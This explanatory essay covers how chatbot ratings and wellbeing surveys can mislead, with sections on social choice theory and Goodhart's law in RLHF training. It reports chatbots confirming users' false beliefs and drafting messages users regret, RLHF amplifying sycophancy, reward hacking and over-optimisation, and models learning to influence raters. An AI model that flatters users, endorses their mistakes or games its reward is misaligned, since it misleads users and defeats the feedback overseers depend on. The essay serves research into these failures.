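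On 6 April 2009, Gallup added a question about whether people were satisfied with their personal lives, placing it between the political questions and the ladder. The gap between the two halves fell to less than 0.1 of a rung. Because the published average combined both halves, it made its biggest jump of the three years that day, although nothing of note had happened to most Americans. Anyone who trusted the uncorrected figures would have concluded that the country had more than recovered from the crisis by the spring of 2009, when unemployment was still rising.

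People who had heard the political questions were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though Gallup asked about that some 16 questions later. Their reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness the day before didn't differ significantly from other people's, and their reports of stress were only slightly higher. Context seems to affect answers about particular feelings on a particular day less than it affects people's judgments of their whole lives.

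Context affects chatbot ratings too. A survey that appears just after a user reaches a message limit will probably get lower ratings than one that appears after a finished task. If a company moved its survey from the first point to the second, it could mistake the rise in ratings for an improvement in the model. A company could also move the survey deliberately to raise its ratings. Gallup could measure the effect of question order because it assigned the order at random, and a chatbot company could measure the effect of timing by randomising when its surveys appear.

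### Evidence that the answers are still informative

People trust these answers despite the large effect context can have, mainly because the answers predict later outcomes, which purely arbitrary answers couldn't do. The OECD's guidelines cite studies that link life satisfaction, positive feelings and sense of purpose to future physical and mental health, success in education and work, and how people vote. The OECD also reviewed a decade of newer research, including a prominent critique of the statistics behind happiness surveys and several replies to it, and concluded that the evidence still supported its core questions.

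The Gallup data also changed in ways that make sense. Worry and stress rose quickly in the summer and autumn of 2008, peaked around the time the stock market hit its low, and eased as it recovered. After Deaton corrected the ladder scores for question order, they no longer showed the implausible full recovery. He found that the measures tracked short-run anxiety well but followed the economy poorly over several years, partly because even huge economic shocks have small effects on average wellbeing.

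Large samples and fixed procedures account for much of this success. The OECD recommends surveying at least 2,000 people and asking them identically worded questions early in the interview, before any question likely to stir strong emotions. Differences between two groups can then be informative even if everyone's answers are a little too high or too low. A single answer from one person is much weaker evidence.

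Chatbot ratings have far less support of this kind. Only 32 turns in the Google logs had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative follow-up message, and the two generally agreed. Developers whose messages had a more positive tone in the first weeks were more likely to use the assistant again later, but the correlation was just 0.15. These results suggest that the signals contain some information about satisfaction with the product, but they don't link the signals to users' health, work or relationships.

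### Approval of conversations that could mislead users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to compare ratings with a possible harm to users, which it calls disempowerment. The researchers came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two academic partners. They consider a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really her own, or actions that don't fit her values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that her neighbours are spying on her, pronounce her partner "toxic", or write every message she sends to a man she is dating.

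The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of those given by human graders. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

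Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The woman writing to her brother could easily end up regretting it too if the chatbot told her to send her accusations.

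To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs-up and compared it with the share across the whole sample.

| What the conversation contained | Approval compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | Higher |
| Potential for value judgments that aren't the user's own | Higher |
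| Potential for actions that don't fit the user's values | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made such a value judgment | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had taken such an action | Much lower |

The low approval in the last two rows is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give poor ratings. It still shows that ratings can reflect harm once the user has noticed it. The result for false beliefs is more worrying. Most of these users went on believing what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to complain, and a company that relied on their ratings would count the conversations as successes.

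Sharma and colleagues caution that the comparison has limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have approved of something other than the doubtful advice. We also can't know how the same user would have rated a different response. People who seek reassurance from a chatbot may rate more generously than people whose code won't run. The pattern held within each subject area, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since users differ within subjects too. A trial that gave similar users different responses at random would be a much better test.

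The share of problematic conversations in the rated sample rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The researchers also suggest that, as models improved, fewer people had basic failures to complain about, so emotional conversations made up a larger share of those rated. A trend in ratings can therefore come from a change in who rates.

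A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that severe cases are so rare that mistakes by the grader could account for many of them. The 0.076% figure is about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750. This is a serious problem for the estimates of how common severe cases are. It matters less for the comparison of ratings, because random mistakes would add ordinary conversations to the flagged group and pull its approval towards the average. Mistakes would create a false difference only if the grader tended to flag harmless conversations that users especially liked, for example because Claude was warm and encouraging.

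### Testing a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which scores responses during training, favours disempowering responses. They had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites such a response, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to lead to a disempowering response. Claude wrote 32 responses to each conversation, and another model judged whether each response supported disempowerment.

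They then used best-of-N sampling, drawing N responses and keeping the one the preference model scored highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the model rewards. The share of disempowering responses among the winners changed little as N rose. It would have risen if the model had favoured such responses overall, and fallen if it had reliably penalised them. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses, didn't favour disempowering responses as users in the rated sample appeared to, but it did little to filter them out. The test doesn't show how a model trained directly on thumbs ratings, as Meta's was on hearts, would behave.

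Some of the examples also make it unclear how bad "disempowering" responses are. In one, a tired user with a report due at five, who hasn't eaten by the early afternoon, asks Claude to "just decide for me". One response tells him to eat at once, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but adds that he knows his situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and many people in his position would also prefer the first. The researchers concede that their grader sometimes rated responses with identical advice differently because one had added a phrase such as "you know best". Letting Claude make a decision about lunch does little to threaten a user's autonomy, so the preference model's failure to penalise disempowering responses may be less alarming than it first appears.

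### What each signal records

| Signal | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or hearts on a response | Strong reactions soon after reading | Most users' opinions, errors they don't notice and later consequences |
| Follow-up messages | Specific complaints, in the user's own words | Satisfied users who simply leave, and whether a complaint is fair |
| Return visits and long conversations | What users do, without having to ask them | Whether they are enjoying the product, depending on it or stuck |
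| Survey after a session | An overall verdict on the visit | People who skip it, and what happens once they act on the advice |
| Single question about life satisfaction | Lasting circumstances, such as income and unemployment | The small effect of any one product |
| Experience sampling | Feelings as they occur | Judgments of life as a whole, and people unwilling to be interrupted |
| Day reconstruction | How feelings differ between activities | Feelings that people have forgotten by the next day, and slow changes in their lives |

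## Adding up answers from different users

Each rating or survey answer comes from one person, but a company usually has to choose one version of a model for many people. Companies commonly average the answers and pick the version with the higher average.

### What an average rating assumes

Suppose users rate a chatbot from one to five stars. After an update, one user's rating rises from 4 to 5 and another's falls from 3 to 2. The average stays the same, so the company concludes that the update made no difference overall. That is right only if the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, both users mean the same thing by their stars, and one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

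A scale is cardinal if its steps are equal amounts, like degrees on a thermometer, and ordinal if only the order carries information, like finishing places in a race. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit that studies wellbeing, gives four conditions for comparing happiness ratings cardinally. People must feel happiness in units, each step on the scale must stand for the same change in happiness, each person must use the scale the same way over time, and different people must use it the same way. The first condition either holds or doesn't, but the other three can fail by degree, so it matters how badly they fail. Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser, in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, describe the evidence on how badly they fail as critically scarce.

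An approval rate is also an average, with a thumbs-up counting as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. It leaves out how much each user gained or lost. Suppose a chatbot stops listing allergens in its recipes. Of 100 users, 90 find the recipes quicker to read and gain 1 unit of welfare each. The other ten have allergies, and each loses 20 units because they now have to check every ingredient themselves. If everyone rates the change honestly, 90% approve of it. The change in total welfare is

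90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110

or −1.1 per user. The total would have risen if each of the ten had lost less than 9 units, but the approval rate would have been the same.

### Robbins, Arrow and Harsanyi

The figure of −110 depends on an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain in welfare is larger or smaller than another's. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that science can't make such comparisons. An observer can find out that a user prefers recipes with allergens listed, and what she would give up to have them. But no observation could show that her loss is 20 times the size of someone else's gain, and nobody can look into another person's mind to check.

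Robbins accepted that people compare each other's welfare all the time, but regarded these comparisons as value judgments. In a later comment, he retold the story of a Brahmin who heard Bentham's principles explained and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins preferred to treat people as equally capable of happiness, but he knew of no experiment that could prove the Brahmin wrong. Many economists came to share his doubts. According to the Happier Lives Institute, "utility" came to mean preference rather than happiness, and the profession effectively gave up on comparing people's feelings.

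A company that avoids such comparisons still has each user's ranking of the options. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn everyone's rankings into a reasonable collective ranking. The usual modern version of his theorem sets these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have, and its results are consistent. If it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
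- If everyone prefers A to B, the rule puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting, for example, can give inconsistent results. Suppose three users rank the responses to the woman's letter to her brother from best to worst. The first ranks them flatter, help, challenge. The second ranks them help, challenge, flatter, and the third ranks them challenge, flatter, help. Two of the three prefer flattery to help, two prefer help to a challenge, and two prefer a challenge to flattery, so whichever response the company picks, a majority would prefer another.

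A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare of many individuals into one ranking or number for the group. Arrow's version used only each person's ranking of the options. Sen later showed that adding the size of each person's gains, which star ratings might capture, doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those gains can also be compared between people. An average rating makes that comparison by assuming that a star is worth the same to everyone.

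The economist John Harsanyi argued that adding up utilities is legitimate. In 1953 he asked what a person would choose if she didn't know whose position she would occupy. If she had an equal chance of being any of the 100 recipe users, with that user's needs and tastes, she would have a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Her expected change would be −1.1, the same as the average across users, so she would reject the update.

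Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 doesn't need this thought experiment. It assumes that individuals and society both follow the standard rules of rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't set the weights a₁ to aₙ, so giving everyone equal weight still requires an interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi thought people could make one by imagining themselves in another person's place, since human minds work in broadly similar ways. Robbins's doubt applies here too, because imagining someone's feelings doesn't measure them. Some comparisons are still easy. Most people would agree, even without a common unit, that a missing allergen warning matters more to someone with a nut allergy than a few extra lines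 matter to someone without the allergy.

The economist Peter Diamond also objected in 1967 that the sum is the same whether a prize is given outright to one of two equally deserving people or they toss a coin for it, though many people think the coin is fairer. Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent people's choices under risk, which may not measure how well their lives are going.

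### How a change of scale can reverse an average

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, raise a problem that would remain even if everyone used a scale the same way. The numbers on a happiness scale only show the order of the answers, so any other increasing numbers would fit equally well. Suppose a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Everyone in group X chooses the middle answer, while group Y splits evenly between the lowest and the highest.

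| Numbers assigned to the three answers | Average of X | Average of Y | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 | Y |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | X |

Scoring the three answers 1, 2 and 5 makes the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" three times as large as the step below it, while scoring them 1, 4 and 5 makes it a third as large. The answers alone aren't enough to determine which spacing is right.

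If one group gives more of the highest answers and fewer of the lowest, it will have the higher average under any scoring that gives happier answers higher numbers. Bond and Lang argue that this still doesn't show the group is happier, because each answer covers a range of happiness. In an example from their 2016 draft, 20% of group A say they are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. The figures for group B are 28%, 53% and 19%, so B looks happier.

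Researchers commonly assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. If the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, the best-fitting curves have an average of 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. But B's curve is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.68 compared with 0.59, so the unhappiest people in B are unhappier than those in A. Replacing each person's happiness h with −e^(−2h) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the differences at the unhappy end. The averages become about −0.75 for A and −0.77 for B, which puts A ahead. Bond and Lang prove that some change of scale will reverse the ranking whenever the two curves have different widths, as they almost always do in large samples.

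A companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, retested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2014) gives the results for countries. Ghana could rank as the happiest country or the third least happy depending on the scale, but it was hard to find a scale that made Iraq look happy.

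This problem is clearest when an update divides a chatbot's users. If the new version gets more one-star and more five-star ratings than the old one, which version has the higher average can depend on the numbers the company assigns to the stars. The company can at least check whether the new version has a larger share of ratings at or above each level from two to five stars. If it does, it will have the higher average under any numbering that gives more stars a higher value. With thumbs up and thumbs down, the choice of numbers can't change which version is ahead, but only because thumbs don't record how strongly users feel.

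### Evidence on how people use scales

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested whether ratings predict what people do next. They used up to 34 years of surveys from Germany, Britain and Australia in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and checked whether those people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the following year. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, employment and education, though often by a small margin. The relationship was also close to linear, so a one-point drop in satisfaction was associated with a similar rise in the chance of leaving at most points on the scale.

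This makes a very uneven spacing such as 1, 4, 5 less plausible. It doesn't prove that the steps are equal, because the chance of leaving may not rise evenly with unhappiness. Bond and Lang had already pointed out that results can depend on which outcome researchers use to fix the scale. If people space their answers only slightly unevenly, most findings will keep their direction, but estimates of how much of one good makes up for the loss of another can change considerably.

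Kaiser and Oswald's more demanding analysis compared each person with their own average over the years, so it can't show that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people answer one differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Scale use varied substantially among about 3,350 online participants, and the differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. A company that compares average ratings between countries or age groups may therefore be measuring rating habits as well as satisfaction.

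An A/B test avoids part of this problem because random assignment puts similar numbers of harsh and generous raters in each group. But some raters still have more influence than others. Someone who uses the whole range from 1 to 5 can move the average four times as far as someone who only gives a 4 or a 5.

### Preference training as a vote

RLHF usually starts from choices between two responses, which avoids the problem of how people use a numerical scale. The reward model then turns everyone's choices into one score for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this works like a voting rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses:

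Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other responses b

The result follows from the pairwise preference loss. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the predicted share of comparisons each response wins equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so a response that wins more often ends up with a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

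In the recipe example, the version without allergens wins 90% of comparisons if users always choose the version that is better for them. The reward model therefore scores it ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above the other. The gap would be the same if the ten users with allergies had each lost 2 units or 2,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly harms those who need the money.

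Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count does rank responses in the same order as average utility if individual tastes vary around each response's average in the same random way. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous because the model might then cater to the people with the most extreme views.

Borda counts also break Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer a short recipe and 40 prefer one that lists allergens. The company then adds a clumsy paraphrase of the allergen recipe, which everyone considers worse than the original. The 60 rank the paraphrase last, while the 40 still prefer it to the short recipe. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the allergen recipe now beats the short one by 140 points to 120, although no user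 has changed their ranking of those two.

| Response | Win rate with two candidates | Win rate with the paraphrase added |
|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | 60% | 60% |
| Recipe with allergens | 40% | 70% |
| Clumsy paraphrase | – | 20% |

The allergen recipe now comes first because it wins every comparison with its own paraphrase, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this is a particular risk with language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that have close copies, but designers then have to decide what counts as a close copy.

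Voters can exploit the rule too. If the 60 falsely claimed to prefer the paraphrase to the original allergen recipe, the original's win rate would fall to 40% and the short recipe would win again. Ordinary users probably don't know enough to do this, but an organised group of raters might.

Adding up users' feedback can also favour a response most people find acceptable over one that many love and some dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots' answers can feel like "the safe average". Blandness makes a poem worse but may improve advice on a divisive subject.

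Real reward models can also differ from the Borda count, because they score every response with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even though every annotator preferred the first.

### How much average utility preference training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average utility any model could have achieved divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

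They assume that each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that users choose between responses with some randomness. The chance of choosing x over y is σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the function in the pairwise loss and β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. With β = 5, a user who gets 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

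(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5.

The loss comes from small groups with a lot at stake. Suppose β is 5, and a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from a special response and 0 from any other. The rest get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always choose the special response, but the majority also choose it 38% of the time because they have so little at stake. Its win rate is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 50%. The other responses also win about half their comparisons, so the data hardly distinguish the special response from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Comparisons understate intense preferences because a person with ten times as much at stake isn't ten times as likely to choose differently.

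Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 for β = 5. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. In their example, most of the comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The other responses get their scores mainly from comparisons with that one, so the worse of them can score higher. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, achieves the best possible guarantee in both cases. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, instead of giving each response a single score.

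The follow-up paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, is considerably more favourable to RLHF. It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model gives. When there is no mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, and the loss is still moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A company that trains its current model on reactions to that model's own responses should have little mismatch, but one that reuses old logs from very different models may have much more.

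All these guarantees are for the worst case, so a typical loss could be much smaller. They also depend on average utility being a meaningful quantity, which Harsanyi accepted but Robbins didn't.

### Who gains and who loses

A total doesn't show how gains are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives every user 2 units of utility with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the equal distribution because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

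A company can't pursue such a goal with only one comparison from each person. If users split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each one. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases. A company may therefore learn more from a second comparison per user than from doubling the number of users.

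A company also may not have to give everyone the same response. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that uses information a chatbot has about its users, such as their settings or saved memories. The method extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group the company names in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

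The recipe chatbot could do something similar by keeping the allergen list for users who have mentioned an allergy and dropping it for everyone else. If it correctly identified all ten users with allergies, total welfare would rise by 90 instead of falling by 110. But using more information about users creates a risk that a model will also learn which few of them reward manipulation. The method also needs more data to serve smaller groups, and it offers no separate guarantee to groups the company didn't name.

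## Optimising a model against the signal

Once a company has a score for each response, it changes the model to raise the scores. A response can score highly because it helped the user, but also because the rater was in a good mood or because it resembles responses people used to like. The more the company optimises the model for the score, the more these other reasons matter.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy weakens its link to the target. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes outside the range in which the proxy tracked the target. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. In adversarial Goodhart, people or systems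 with their own goals exploit the proxy. Several of these can happen at once.

### Lucky errors

Suppose a response has a true value V to the user, and the company records a signal S = V + N. The noise N might be the user's mood when the rating form appeared. Let V and N be independent, and let both follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with a signal of 3 could be excellent, or it could be ordinary and lucky, but most likely it is fairly good and fairly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule, which simplifies here because both averages are zero:

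expected value, given a signal of s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)) = s / 2

Var is the variance, which equals 1 for both V and N, so the expected value is half the signal.

Suppose the company draws 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest signal. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.5. The signal has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, because it is the sum of two independent quantities, so the highest signal averages about 3.5. The value of the chosen response averages half of that, about 1.8.

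| Responses drawn | Signal of the winner | Value of the winner | Value if the company could select on value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A company that mistook the signal for the value would overestimate its progress, and the error would grow as it searched harder, but users would still benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest to deal with. If the company knows how noisy its signal is, it can discount the scores. Halving every score corrects the estimate but doesn't change which version ranks first. Discounting changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, for instance because one version has 30 ratings and another has 3,000.

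This fairly comforting result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common. If errors are heavy-tailed and a response's signal is enormous, the most likely explanation is one enormous error, and the response is probably ordinary.

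For example, keep V as before, but let the error be at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x². One response in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. The response with the highest signal out of 100 now has an expected value of only about 0.3. The highest out of 10,000 typically has a signal of around 120 and an expected value of about 0.03, which is hardly better than a response picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the same contrast. Goodhart's law is weak when errors are normally distributed, but when their tail follows a power law and is thicker than the target's, as in this example, the signal and the target are negatively correlated among the top scores.

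Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not limit such damage. A model could behave exactly as before in almost every conversation but, in a tiny fraction of them, give a response that the signal hugely overrates. Its average score would rise sharply and the penalty would stay small, but users would be no better off than with the original model. But if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to value, loosening the penalty keeps increasing value as long as better responses exist.

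They tested two openly available reward models on random text and text written by a language model to find out which case is realistic. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They doubt that errors are unrelated to value, and their proof shows only that a disastrous model can exist, so training might never produce it. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A predicted probability of a thumbs-up can't exceed 1, so a company that uses it as the reward is safe from this particular failure. Minutes of use and numbers of messages have no such limit, and a few extreme users could distort them.

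### Beyond the range of the old data

A signal can also fail when it contains no noise. Let a be how agreeable a chatbot is. Suppose users' approval equals a, while their wellbeing equals a − a². The first term stands for the benefit of warmth and encouragement, and a² for the harm from agreement that the facts don't justify.

| Agreeableness (a) | Approval (a) | Wellbeing (a − a²) |
|---|---|---|
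| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |

Approval and wellbeing rise together until agreeableness reaches 0.5. Beyond that, approval keeps rising but wellbeing falls. At 1, the chatbot does users no more good than one with no agreeableness, and at 2 it does them serious harm, even though they approve of it more than ever. If the company's past responses had been spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the correlation between approval and wellbeing would have been 0.99. The company would have had excellent evidence for using approval as a proxy for wellbeing, because none of those responses was agreeable enough to hurt anyone.

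This is the kind of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant attribute to an overly simple model. The straight line fits the old data well but fails outside them. They also describe a second kind, in which the relationship changes at a boundary, such as the highest wind speed a gauge can measure. A five-star scale has a similar boundary, since a user who already gives five stars cannot record a further improvement.

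The formula for wellbeing is invented, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested real reward models for a similar tendency in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took factual questions and added a hint of the user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

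They then applied best-of-N sampling to a chat model's responses. A larger N made the selected response more likely to endorse the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to do so on the others. A version of the chat model also agreed with mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

Their theory explains how a modest bias among raters can become a model's normal behaviour. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and responses that endorse it all score exactly one point more than those that don't. Under the pairwise formula, a one-point gap means that raters prefer the agreeing response 73%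 of the time. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, β = 2 to 65% and β = 3 to 83%. If the chatbot had started at 1%, β = 3 would raise the rate only to 17%. Shapira and colleagues similarly find that training has little agreement to amplify when the original model is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks.

They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because she is more likely to share the mistaken belief. They didn't test this, but it matters for user feedback, where the person who asks is always the one who rates.

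They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep such responses as common as they were before training. In the example, the penalty would be one point. The difficulty is recognising these responses. A developer can check a trivia answer but has no reference answer for the woman's account of her quarrel with her brother. A model trained against an unreliable detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

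### Signals that change without the target

In the agreeableness example, a little extra warmth does some good, but with causal Goodhart even a small amount of optimisation may achieve nothing. For example, Meta's model learned to say "bye" more often, but the extra farewells did not make its conversations more pleasant. In a similar example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score answers by their length. Training then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

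A company can also alter the signal directly, for instance by changing when its survey appears. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. In the best-known story, which may not be true, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A product team whose bonus depends on the approval rate has an incentive to show the rating buttons only when users are likely to be pleased. An organised group of users could vote for responses that promote its cause, and a trained model can learn to influence the people who rate it.

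### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. Then they optimised a chat model against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

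They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when the new model gives every response the same probability as the starting model and grows as the two diverge. With d as its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the training pressure in Shapira and colleagues' theory. When α and β are both 1, the curve for best-of-n sampling is d − d², the same shape as wellbeing in the agreeableness example. In general, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

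Noise alone couldn't have caused the fall, because the gold score would then have kept rising. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the chat model moved away from the kinds of response the reward model had trained on. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this last result may depend on their settings, and that the curves may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the reward.

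For a company that wants to improve wellbeing, a more important limitation is that the gold model represents what raters would say, so the curves show only the loss from predicting ratings badly. If people also approve of things that do them no good, wellbeing could start to fall while the gold score is still rising.

### What later work changed

Later research found the same pattern under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train the chat model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the problem persists across all the main approaches. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it when the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. On a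 demanding medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

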